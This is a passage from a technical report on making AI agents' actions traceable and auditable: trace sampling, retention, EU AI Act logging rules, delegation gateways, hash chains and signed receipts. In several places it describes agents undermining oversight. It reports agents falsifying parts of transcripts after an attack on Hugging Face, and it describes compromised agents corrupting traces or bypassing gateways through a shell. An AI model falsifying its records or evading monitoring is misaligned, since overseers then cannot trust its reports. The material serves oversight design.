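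The rule for what counts as an error also needs care, because it will keep the refund run for its timeout if it checks every span but drop the run if it checks only the top one.

Even the better rule misses harm when every span ends without an error. This can happen when an agent refunds the wrong customer, sends someone else's itinerary, or pays twice because a client library repeated the request inside one tool span. A more reliable rule for the travel company is to keep every run that calls the refund tool, whatever the outcome.

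The table below compares these rules for the travel company, assuming that 2% of runs contain an error, 5% call the refund tool, and all 20 double refunds began with a recorded timeout.

| Rule | Runs kept a month | Text stored | Double refunds kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at random | 2,000 | 74 MB | 0.2 on average |
| 10% at random | 20,000 | 740 MB | 2 on average |
| Every run with an error in any span | 4,000 | 148 MB | 20 |
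| Every run that calls the refund tool | 10,000 | 370 MB | 20 |
| Every run | 200,000 | 7.4 GB | 20 |

If five of the 20 double refunds had come from silent retries inside the client library, the error rule would keep only 15, but the refund rule would still keep all 20.

A rule that keeps runs based on the tools they used works only if someone knows in advance which tools can do harm. It would drop a run in which the agent leaked personal details in an ordinary reply. It also works badly for coding agents, which often do everything through a single shell tool, so every run would match. A narrower rule would have to depend on the commands themselves, which default traces don't include.

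For an agent the size of the travel company's, saving disk space is a poor reason to drop any run. Privacy is a better reason to limit what the company keeps, and it can limit the text without losing the runs. It could keep the spans of all runs, but the text only of runs that call the refund tool. It could also keep the text of all runs and the spans of only some, because OpenTelemetry instrumentation that supports the upload hook is meant to call it whether or not the run's spans are in the sample. The stored text then needs its own copy of the trace ID and the time, because there may be no span that links to it.

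### How soon logs disappear

The model's provider may not have a copy of what a company failed to record, though companies sometimes assume it will. OpenAI describes two kinds of data that it stores for customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. The first is abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, responses and the output of automatic classifiers. OpenAI keeps these for up to 30 days by default, with exceptions such as a legal duty to keep them longer. The second is data that some API features store because they need it to complete a task.

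OpenAI keeps the monitoring logs to enforce its usage policies, so a customer shouldn't treat them as an archive. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* adds that qualifying organisations can set their own retention period or choose a "zero data retention" policy for the API. Even under that policy, OpenAI may store data that some API features need to complete a task, and it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. A company that chooses the policy for privacy may itself hold the only full record of what its agent read and wrote. Retention periods vary between providers and contracts, so a company needs to check the terms of each provider its agents use.

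Harm can take much longer than 30 days to come to light. Services Australia heard of the OpenAI agent's actions on a government portal only after twelve weeks. If the agent's operator had kept its logs for 30 days, they would have been gone for almost eight weeks by then. A sensible retention period therefore depends on how long after an action a customer, an auditor or another company might first ask about it.

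Different parts of a trace usually need different retention periods. Spans without text contain much less personal information and are useful for longer, for example to show how often the agent repeated refund calls last year. The travel company might keep these spans for two years and the text of refund runs for six months. It also needs a way to stop automatic deletion of particular runs as soon as someone reports a problem, because an investigation can outlast the normal retention period.

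### What the EU AI Act requires

The 2024 text of the European Union's AI Act divides logging duties for systems it classes as high-risk between providers and deployers. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these records must help people identify situations in which the system might present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after its release, and monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. These logs must include the start and end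 of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

For other high-risk systems, the Act leaves people to judge what contents suit the system's purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk. With default settings, its trace might show that it opened 40 applications and called a ranking tool, but not the text that would show why it put someone last. Timings and tool names alone are unlikely to show whether the agent poses a risk of discrimination.

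Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the automatic logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The *Records guide* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, quotes both. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires them to keep.

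Each duty covers only logs under that party's control. A company that calls an agent on someone else's platform may hold only the top span. Keeping that span would satisfy Article 26(6), but the platform's operator would hold the useful records. A deployer that wants those records has to secure access to them in its contract.

None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives 2 August 2026 as the earlier date for stand-alone systems. The new dates are:

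- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of products under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market when the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It isn't obvious whether a new model or an extra tool counts as a significant change to an agent's design. A company that records the agent's version, model and tool definitions can at least show what changed and when.

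The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the power to order companies under its supervision to retain data it needs to assess their compliance. It mainly supervises companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and operators of very large online platforms with AI built in. The Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but the minimum retention period for logs is six months, so without such an order the logs could be gone for most of those five years.

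### Agents outside these duties

The logging rules probably wouldn't cover most of the agents in this report's examples. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk fields, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds biometrics, migration and access to essential services. An agent that refunds travel bookings, pays suppliers' invoices or edits code doesn't fall into any of these fields merely because it can move money or change files.

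Being an agent doesn't make a system high-risk. The European Union's Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" as a type of technology in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. Even in a listed field, a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk, if it documents this assessment before release. The duties might not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were running in an internal test.

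For all these agents, whether a company keeps logs depends on its contracts, other laws such as accounting rules, and its own interest in being able to explain what happened.

### Data-protection law and deletion

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, a company needs a purpose for holding personal data, should collect no more than that purpose requires, and should delete the data once it is no longer needed for that purpose. AESIA accordingly advises organisations to keep records for an appropriate period and then delete them securely.

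datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the AI Act's six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. It is a minimum for logs of high-risk systems, and even that gives way where data-protection law provides otherwise. It therefore doesn't give a company permission to keep every transcript for six months, and certainly not for longer. The company still has to justify the text it captures, and a log that meets the AI Act's purposes without customers' names is easier to justify than one with them.

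The AI Act doesn't require the travel company to keep its refund agent's traces, but the GDPR limits how long it can keep the customer messages in them. The company has a good argument for keeping the text of runs that moved money, since customers can dispute refunds. Keeping every conversation about opening hours for two years in case one turns out to matter would be harder to justify.

Customers can also ask a company to erase their data, though the GDPR lets the company keep what it needs for legal claims. Recording full text on the spans makes these requests laborious, because one customer's message can appear in every prompt of a run and in each product that received the trace. If the spans instead refer to a single stored copy, the company can delete the text once and keep the timings.

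### Standards for AI logging

The AI Act doesn't define a log format, and standards bodies are working on more detailed requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

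Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European work connects it to the AI Act. A company that follows a European standard harmonised under the Act is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Without such a standard, the company has to argue for itself that its logs are sufficient.

When Smith wrote in June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft and prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft. StandICT.eu still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft in early September. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body, uses the designation ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication in 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, an entry from the start of 2026, gave 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European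 version. If that date holds, companies with stand-alone high-risk systems will have less than six months to adjust their logging before the duties begin.

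## Linking an action to the person, agent and system behind it

Keeping records of the refund run for six months helps the travel company only if they link the payment to an agent, and the agent to someone responsible for it. Traces can help make these links because services can pass a trace's identifiers to one another.

### How a trace passes between services

The usual format for this is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The calling service adds a header called `traceparent` to its web request:

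```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The leading `00` is the version of the format. The next 32 characters are the trace ID, and the 16 after them are the parent ID, which is the ID of the caller's span. The last two characters hold flags, one of which indicates whether the caller may have kept the trace. The receiving service opens a span with the same trace ID and makes the caller's span its parent. If it calls a third service, it sends the same trace ID but puts its own span's ID in the parent field. A reader can therefore start from any span and follow the parents back to the root.

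The chain breaks wherever a program doesn't read the header or pass it on, and agents often create such places:

- **A shell.** When a coding agent runs a script, the tool span covers the command, but the programs that the script starts don't receive a web header. The agent's program can put the trace ID in an environment variable, but many command-line programs won't look for it there.
- **A shared account.** The header may arrive intact, but the receiving service may log only the account. If two agents and three employees all log in as `support`, the payment service's log shows `support` for all five.
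- **Another company's agent.** The other company may start a new trace at its boundary, which the standard allows, or it may store its spans where the first company can't read them.
- **A long pause.** An agent that waits three days for a supplier's reply may resume in a new process with a new trace ID. Unless its program saved the old ID and links the two traces, a reader has only the conversation ID to connect them, if the program recorded one.

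The records linking an action to its source can be split across separate logs even within one company. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which five agents record their model and tool calls with software built on OpenTelemetry. Each agent writes its own log, so an engineer following one request has to join the logs of every agent it reached. Passing the trace context in the A2A messages the agents already exchange would link those logs directly.

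### What accountability needs besides order

Even an unbroken chain shows only that the refund call came from the support agent's run, not who asked for the refund or whose authority the agent used. The customer asked for it but has no authority over the travel company's money. The agent acted on the company's authority, which might let it refund up to €500 without asking an employee. OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents cover little of this information.

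| Question | Nearest attribute on the agent's spans | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Conversation ID, if available | Which person was in the conversation |
| Which agent acted? | Agent ID, name and version, if available | Whether these values are true |
| Under whose authority? | None | The person or department that gave the agent the task |
| What could it do? | Tool definitions, if the user turns them on | Limits on each tool, such as a maximum refund |
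| Who approved? | None | The approver, the time and what they saw |

Developers can add their own attributes for the missing items, but another company's tools won't recognise the names. The values are also only as reliable as the agent's program that writes them.

The record of a permission must also be exact. If the €500 limit applies to each call, the agent stayed within its authority both times. If it applies to each booking, the second call broke the rule. The company would need to know which version of the rule was in force that day.

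### Early proposals for agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the need for "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assesses three ways to get it. Agent identifiers would show the other party to an interaction that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring would flag problems during a run. Activity logs would record some of an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators could reconstruct an incident. Chan and colleagues also warn that these measures could harm privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold the records.

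Their proposal has an obvious gap, which they discussed. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer may keep no log and attach no identifier. They suggested that the companies that supply computing power or tools to such agents could require logs and identifiers as a condition of service.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for single instances of a system, such as one chat session, so that an investigator would know whom to ask about it. A2A's agent cards are less specific, because a card describes a service and its provider, and thousands of runs may share it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes extending the protocols that already let people log in to one website with an account from another, so that an agent could prove who had delegated a task to it and with what limits.

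### Recording the delegation at a gateway

An agent's logs can fail to show which task each call belonged to, even when the agent presented valid credentials for every call. Mishra and Sharad (2026) study this problem in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent, which may cover many traces.

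In one example, an agent working for one user reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report, all within a short time. Each action has its own trace. The logs are consistent with one task if an investigator groups the actions by time, two if by tool and five if by trace.

Mishra and Sharad also prove that if nothing in the logs encodes the delegation, nobody can work it out from them, because two different assignments of actions to delegations would leave identical logs. Their six-event example fails as printed, since the two groupings it compares contain the same events, but the proof doesn't rely on it. The result doesn't apply to a company that issues a new credential for every task and whose tools log that credential, because its logs already record the delegation.

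Their solution is a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway can be a library, a proxy or a layer around MCP. It authenticates the person who delegates a task and creates a delegation ID tied to that person. It then intercepts each tool call, attaches the ID, translates the tool's own operation into a common verb such as "read", "write" or "share", and writes a record. Each record must include the time, event ID, delegation ID, user, agent, tool and verb. Trace IDs are optional.

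When an agent starts a sub-agent, the gateway can record the sub-agent's delegation as a child of the agent's own, so that one search finds the actions of both. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records the delegation as unknown instead of leaving the field blank. It doesn't rely on an ID that the agent supplies, because a compromised agent could attribute its actions to someone else's task.

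These records would show who delegated the task and which agent acted. They include permissions and approvals only if the company's systems also emit events for them. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the quarter's sales, and the agent also reads a table of employees' pay and posts a breakdown to a large Slack channel. The gateway's records link all of these actions to one delegation, and a check can flag the first access to pay data if no approval had widened the task. The records can't show whether the user wanted the pay breakdown or whether a hidden instruction in a document caused it.

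Mishra and Sharad measured what share of a delegation's actions each grouping method could recover, mostly on simulated data with 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and trace IDs on only 60–80% of events. Grouping by trace recovered a median of 6% in tasks with parallel work in several tools, where the typical delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces of trace. It recovered 4% in tasks with many retries, where the typical delegation was split into 55. It recovered everything in tasks with several cooperating agents, but only because each simulated delegation there happened to produce one connected trace. Grouping by time also had a median of 100%, but this measure doesn't penalise a method for including other people's actions.

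The tests are better evidence for the problem than for the solution. The gateway got a perfect score because of the test's design, in which the gateway also recorded the correct answers. The score also covers only calls that passed through the gateway, which the simulation set at 80% of calls. Mishra and Sharad also counted how many groupings each rival method left possible, but their figures conflict, so they are a poor basis for ranking the methods. For the tasks with several agents, the text reports a median of 10,856 for grouping by trace, but the results table gives that figure for grouping by time. The table lists 1 for grouping by trace and 107,718 for a method that combines the two.

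In a small deployment with real tool calls, the gateway added 247 bytes to each record and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. The travel company's agent makes about 600,000 tool calls a month, so its records would grow by roughly 150 MB a month. The main difficulty is that an agent with a shell can often contact a service directly, leaving no record at the gateway.

### Joining agent records with operating-system records

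When an agent acts through a shell, the operating system may hold the only independent record on the agent's side. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes an open-source program that joins an agent's records with observations of processes, files and network connections on the same machine. The agent's record of a command shows that the model requested it, but not that it ran. The operating system can record that a process contacted an address without showing which agent was responsible. An earlier system, AgentSight, also combined the two kinds of record on Linux, and ExecWeave adds labels for how well the evidence supports each link.

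For each command in the agent's records, ExecWeave looks for processes that started within the next three seconds, or less if the command finished or another began sooner. It keeps those whose program name or arguments fit the command. If exactly one process remains, it links the two and marks the link as inferred and not causal. If several remain, it makes no link, because a wrong one could attribute one agent's action to another.

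This rule worked as intended when several matching processes were visible. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process from the data and left a similar one, ExecWeave could link the command to the wrong process. This could easily happen in practice, because the version of ExecWeave that runs on all operating systems checks for processes at intervals and misses some that start and end in between. Checking every 20 milliseconds, it caught 18 of 30 processes that lived for about 16 milliseconds. Checking every half second, it caught none that short and only 13 of 30 that lived for about a quarter of a second. A more thorough version for Linux follows the system calls of the processes it traces.

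Collecting these records also increased the median running time of three test workloads by 62% to 409%. The shortest test took 0.47 seconds instead of 0.09, and the longest took 6.7 seconds instead of 4.1. The test programs wrote many files and started many processes, which gives such a tool the most work, but coding agents do the same. A company might accept the slowdown for a risky agent or during an investigation, but not for everything it runs.

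Wong and Chen also tested ExecWeave on one real run, with three agents built in the AutoGen framework and a model on the same machine. It recorded the framework's process and its connection to the model, and linked all three agents to that one process. The operating system's records could confirm that the framework had contacted the model, but not which agent was responsible. If an agent used a tool on someone else's server, the records would show only the connection to that server.

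### What influenced an action and what justified it

Records that identify the agent and the process still don't show why the agent acted. Wang and colleagues represent a run as a provenance graph. Some of its nodes are items with content, such as a tool's output or a claim, and others are steps, such as a tool call. Nine kinds of link, grouped into four families, connect the nodes. The table applies these kinds of link to the refund run.

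| Family | Links | Example from the refund run | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | use, generate, update | The second refund call generated a confirmation | Mostly read from the log |
| Causal | trigger, depend on | The timeout triggered the second refund call | Usually by changing the suspected cause and replaying the run |
| Content | derive | The amount in the call came from the booking record | Compare the two texts |
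| Support | support, contradict, invalidate | The confirmation supports the claim that the customer received €480 | A person or model judges the two texts |

Order in time isn't one of the nine. It stays in the timestamps, because one step can follow another without depending on it.

The second refund call shows why Wang and colleagues separate cause from support. The timeout probably caused the call, since the model requested it directly afterwards. But the call was justified only if the first refund had failed, and a timeout doesn't establish that. In the graph, a "trigger" link would connect the timeout to the second call, with no "support" link between them. The payment service's log would later contradict the assumption that the first refund had failed, and an "invalidate" link would mark that assumption as unusable without deleting it.

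More detailed logging can't establish a "depend on" link, which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, or a "support" link, which is a judgement about content. Wang and colleagues therefore advise an organisation that needs auditable agents to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on a fixed procedure for judging evidence. To test the trigger in the refund run, the company could replay the run against a test copy of the payment service that replies promptly instead of timing out. It would need several replays because the model may answer differently each time.

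The agent's own explanation of an action is weaker evidence. A model can cite a document it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions, so Wang and colleagues record such explanations as "declared" by the agent. They also leave open whether to link an action to the policy that authorised it. A delegation ID would partly help by connecting the action to a person, but the policy would need its own record.

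### Matching the refund trace with the payment log

Suppose the travel company obtains the payment service's entries for the booking. They list two refunds of €480 each, completed 10.7 and 12.8 seconds after the run began, so the customer received €960. The company still has to establish that its agent requested both, because an employee might have issued one by hand while the customer was waiting.

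The second refund is easy to match if the company captured tool results, because the confirmation would normally include the payment service's reference number. The service will have created a number for the first refund too, but its reply never reached the agent. That leaves one unmatched call and one unmatched payment for the same booking and amount, at about the same time. They probably belong together, but the same reasoning can lead ExecWeave to pick the wrong process when the true one is missing. If employees and the agent share a login, an employee's manual refund would fit equally well.

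A request key removes the doubt. Before each call, the agent's program creates a unique key, writes it on the `execute_tool` span and sends it with the request. The payment service stores it with the payment, and anyone with both records can match them:

| Request key | Agent's trace | Payment service's log |
|---|---|---|
| `rf-71` | Refund call, 5.1–10.1 s, timeout | €480 paid at 10.7 s |
| `rf-72` | Refund call, 12.1–12.9 s, no error | €480 paid at 12.8 s |

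The sender has to create the key, because a number created by the payment service gets lost in the case that matters here. The span ID in the `traceparent` header could also serve as the key, but only if the payment service logs it, and an outside company may not. Wong and Chen treat a shared request identifier as proof that two records concern the same request, but not as proof of cause. The match shows that the agent sent both refund requests, but the reason for the second has to be found in the rest of the run.

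An idempotency key is meant to prevent double payments like this one, so it has to stay the same when the agent retries. The request key couldn't have prevented the second payment because it has to change with each attempt to keep the attempts distinct in the records. In the refund run, the model asked for the retry as a new tool call, so the agent's program would have had to build the idempotency key from something both calls shared, such as the conversation ID and the booking number. A key based on the tool call's ID would have changed, and the service would still have paid twice.

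Request keys let the company match a whole month of refunds to spans without waiting for complaints. If a payment's key appears on a timed-out span, the agent may have repeated that refund. A payment with no matching span either came from outside the traced path, for example through an employee's login, or belongs to a run whose records are missing. The matching doesn't require the text of customers' messages, so the company can do it with the spans it keeps for two years.

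## Making a trace that can be trusted as evidence

Matching payments to spans can settle a dispute only if the other side trusts the spans. The travel company runs the agent, keeps its traces, and may be the party at fault. Before relying on the refund trace, an auditor would want to know who wrote each record, whether the agent or the company could have changed it afterwards, and whether any records are missing.

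Wang and colleagues use the term trace assurance for protection against later changes, and they distinguish traces that are merely logged, tamper-evident (so that a change leaves a detectable mismatch) or attested. In computer security, attestation usually means that a party or device other than the record's keeper vouches for it. Their survey found no mention of tamper evidence, signing or attestation in the published descriptions of observability and provenance systems. A reader of those systems' traces has to trust whoever holds them. Such trust is good enough for debugging, where one team writes and reads the trace, but not for an audit.

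This finding is based on what developers wrote about their systems, not on tests. Wang and colleagues collected their 71 works by following citations from 15 starting papers, without an independent second reviewer, and they caution that a system missing from their tables may still exist. They also advise more caution about observability than about some other areas, because more of the work there had not been peer reviewed. Several research designs from 2026 do protect agents' records, mostly with techniques much older than agents.

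### Who writes the record

| Where the record is made | What it can show | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | What the model states it did | Anything the model omits or gets wrong | The model, and anyone whose text reaches its prompt |
| The framework or harness | Model calls, tool requests and the results that came back | What happened after a request left | The operator, and the agent if it can write to the same files |
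| A gateway | Calls that pass through it | Calls that bypass it | The operator or the gateway's vendor |
| The operating system | Processes, files and network connections | Which agent was responsible, and what a remote service did | Whoever administers the machine |
| The receiving system | Requests that arrived and what it did with them | Everything the agent did elsewhere | The company that runs the service |

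An agent's own report of what it did is weaker evidence than the framework's records, because the model generates the report like any other text, while ordinary code writes the records as each call happens. But Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that an attack that takes over an agent can also corrupt the code that writes its trace, and that a dishonest operator can rewrite the trace before the agent's owner sees it.

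The first danger is more serious in some setups than in others. A model that can only look up bookings and request refunds can't edit the harness's log, but a coding agent whose shell runs under the same user account as the harness may be able to change the log file or send false spans to a Collector that accepts them from any program. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, all on a small scale. A company can reduce this risk by running the agent's tools under an account that can't write to the logs and sending each span to another machine as soon as it ends.

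Gateways and operating systems can record an agent's activity from outside its program. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF Instrumentation. eBPF runs small programs inside the operating system's core, and the tool uses it to observe running Linux applications without changes to their source code. A company can therefore get some telemetry from an agent whose developers wrote no instrumentation. But the company's administrators control the gateway and the machine, so these records protect better against a misbehaving agent than against a dishonest company.

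Figuera reviews several projects that sign records of agents' actions, and in most of them the operator's side holds the signing key. Pipelock is one of these projects, and its makers rank signing inside the agent's own process as the weakest arrangement. Their product signs in a separate process that the operator runs, and they plan to add signing by an independent third party.

### A hash chain on three records

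The simplest protection is append-only storage, where the account that writes records can add new ones but can't change or delete old ones. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests using a database with write-once settings or append-only files. But an administrator can often lift these restrictions, so a company also needs a way to detect changes.

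A hash chain does this by storing a hash with each record, computed from that record and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code. The first record has no predecessor, so its hash uses a fixed starting value.

A toy function shows how the chain works. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund amount and keeps the last three digits. The starting hash is 1. Suppose the log contains a €110 refund to another customer, followed by the two €480 refunds from the refund run. Later, someone changes the amount in the second record to €48.

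| Record | Original amount | Stored hash | Correct hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €110 | 7 × 1 + 110 = **117** | 117 |
| 2 | €480 | 7 × 117 + 480 = 1,299 → **299** | 7 × 117 + 48 = 867 |
| 3 | €480 | 7 × 299 + 480 = 2,573 → **573** | 7 × 867 + 480 = 6,549 → 549 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 867 for the second record and finds 299 in the log, so something has changed. If the forger replaces 299 with 867, the mismatch moves to the third record, where the auditor gets 549 and finds 573. (With this toy function, the forger could get back to 573 by also changing the third refund to €504. SHA-256 allows no such shortcut.)

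The forger can still recompute every hash after the change, which a computer can do very quickly because the formula is public. A bare chain therefore reveals accidental damage and careless edits, but not changes by someone who can rewrite the whole file.

### Signatures and an outside copy

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the logging program signs each hash, a forger without the key can't produce a valid chain. The key has to be kept where the agent can't read it, such as in a separate signing service. Ojewale and colleagues suggest giving each writer or organisation its own signature, which also shows who added each record.

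An older method from secure logging limits the damage when a key is stolen. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing agents' run records, credits it to Schneier and Kelsey. After each record, the logging program replaces its secret key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at record 500 can forge record 501 but can't rewrite record 499 without detection.

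None of this stops the company that owns the keys from rewriting the log and signing it again. To prove that it hasn't, the company can give the latest hash, 573 in the example, to an outside party before any dispute begins. A rewritten log would end in 549 instead. The hash reveals nothing about customers or refunds. The outside party could be an auditor, a timestamping service or a transparency log, which is a public log that lets anyone check that its operator has only added entries.

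The outside party must have no stake in the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) cites AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's record of activity in its cloud, as an example. CloudTrail supplies digests for checking its logs, but a customer who uses them has to trust Amazon, which is a problem if the dispute is with Amazon. The operator of a public log could also show different versions of it to different readers. *NovaFabric* guards against this by requiring several independent witnesses to sign each published hash before anyone accepts it.

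### What a valid chain leaves open

Suppose the travel company deletes the third record, the second of the two €480 refunds. The remaining hashes, 117 and 299, still form a valid chain, and the log now shows one refund. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but replaying detects a missing end only if the auditor knows from elsewhere how long the chain should be. Their log-checking program would report two events and no mismatch for the shortened log.

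An outside copy solves this only for records that existed when the company sent it. *CUSTOS* (2026), a design for collecting evidence about agents, includes a test of 1,000 alterations to a log of 10,000 entries, with a protected checkpoint every 1,000 records. Its detection claim covers only changes made after a checkpoint, and only while the signing key is safe. The travel company's agent makes about 830 tool calls an hour. At one record per call and a checkpoint every 1,000 records, the latest 72 minutes or so of records could be open to alteration at any time.

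A hash chain cannot show that a record was false when the program wrote it. If the program had recorded €48 at the start, the hashes 117, 867 and 549 would still be correct, and an outside party would still have received 549. A chain also cannot stop a reader from misunderstanding a true record, such as the `timeout` on the first refund call.

If the chain includes a customer's message and the company later erases that message for privacy reasons, the auditor can no longer recompute its hash. To avoid this, the company can put only a hash of the message in the chain and keep the text in the separate store. It should mix a random value into each message's hash and erase that value with the text, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the hash. Wang and colleagues note that collecting less data conflicts with proving that data is intact. They suggest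 that protecting only the structure of a trace (its steps, links and order) might be enough to reveal deletions without disclosing the contents.

A related structure, the Merkle tree, lets the company prove that one record belongs to a set without disclosing the others. It combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single top hash remains. To prove that one refund belongs to a month of 600,000 records, the company needs to show only that record and about 20 hashes.

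### Approvals in the same chain

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail whose chain records model and tool calls, along with which data and settings produced a model, when a company deployed it, what the company changed afterwards, and who approved each step. Approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements about matters such as licensing have their own record types, which include an owner, a reason and a scope.

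In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that turns out not to suit the customer, and the complaint comes months after the chatbot's launch. The bank needs to know which version of the model was running, with which prompt templates, and who approved its release. That information is often spread over experiment trackers, configuration files and emails.

The same trail would help the travel company determine whether the €500 limit applied to each call or to each booking on the day of the double refund, which the agent's spans don't show. A record of the rule's adoption is hard to invent afterwards if it names the approver and an outside party already holds its hash.

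### Receipts from the receiving system

Figuera proposes that the service receiving an agent's call produce the evidence. In his protocol, Sello, the agent presents an authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service checks the token, handles the call, and writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It signs the receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. The owner can find the receipts by searching for a code derived from the token.

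This would have helped with the refund run. The payment service's reply to the first call never reached the agent, but the receipt for that call would have reached the log. The travel company would have found two receipts marked as successful there, without asking the payment service. To check the amounts, it would still need its own copy of the tool arguments, because the receipt holds only a hash of them unless the service adds more.

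Sello is one independent researcher's draft, and Figuera sets out its main weaknesses. An agent that never makes a call leaves no receipt, so a missing action looks the same as an action that nobody attempted. Services could collude with the operator, and none currently has a reason to issue receipts. If an agent uses someone else's credentials, the receipts would be filed under a token that the owner doesn't know to search for.

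### What protection costs

A hash chain takes up little space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so storing one for each of the travel company's 600,000 monthly tool calls would add about 19 MB a month.

There is less evidence on speed. Ojewale and colleagues describe their software's overhead as modest but give no measurements. *CUSTOS* reports speeds for adding records to a chain in one machine's memory, but these exclude sending records over a network and writing them to disk.

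Staff time probably costs more than computing, because someone has to guard the keys, deal with the outside party and regularly recompute the chains, since tampering goes undetected if nobody checks them.

### Finding missing records

A valid hash chain covers only the records that entered it. According to Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Troubleshooting*, telemetry passes through the application, OpenTelemetry's library, the Collector and the product that stores it, and each can drop records silently. If the company builds the chain after the Collector, the chain protects only the records that got that far. If the company builds it earlier, sampling will break the chain unless the company keeps the hash of each dropped record.

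If the program numbers the records of a run, a jump from 6 to 8 shows that record 7 is missing. Numbering alone can't show that records are missing from the end, so the program can also write a closing record with the total number of records. A run without a closing record either crashed or lost its last records, and both are worth investigating.

Default traces already allow some checks of this kind. Each parent ID should match a span in the trace. A program usually sends a span only when the step ends, so after a crash the trace may contain finished tool calls whose parent `invoke_agent` span never arrived. Model spans also normally record why the model stopped. In the refund run, three of the four model calls would show that the model stopped to request a tool, so the trace should contain at least three `execute_tool` spans. If it contained only two, either the harness had refused a call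 or a span was missing.

Missing records are harder to interpret. *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal*, a November 2026 post by OpenTelemetry, points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A heartbeat, a record that a program sends at fixed intervals even when it has nothing to report, distinguishes the two. It has to come from the program that writes the trace, because a heartbeat from another program shows only that the other program is running.

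Heartbeats can also solve most of the truncation problem. If the travel company sends an outside party the number of records and the latest hash every five minutes, nobody can cut more than about 70 tool calls from the end of the trace without causing a mismatch.

Numbering and heartbeats work only for actions that the instrumentation observed. If an agent's script contacts a service directly, the trace may have no gap. The company can find such actions by reconciling the trace with the logs of every system the agent could reach, just as it matches refunds to spans. It can start by listing every credential the agent could use, since the service behind each one may log its activity. This check would miss actions taken with any other credentials the agent obtained, so the company also needs a record of outgoing network connections. Reconciliation also depends on the other parties keeping their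 logs long enough and being willing to share them.

### Recorded reasoning as testimony

Some traces include the model's reasoning, the text it generated before it acted. Wang and colleagues point out that this text is the model's output, not an observation of the computation that led to its action. An investigator will still want to read it first because it seems to explain the run. A company can hash the text, sign it and lodge the hash with a third party to prove that the model generated those words at that time, but this doesn't prove that the words describe the real reason for the action.

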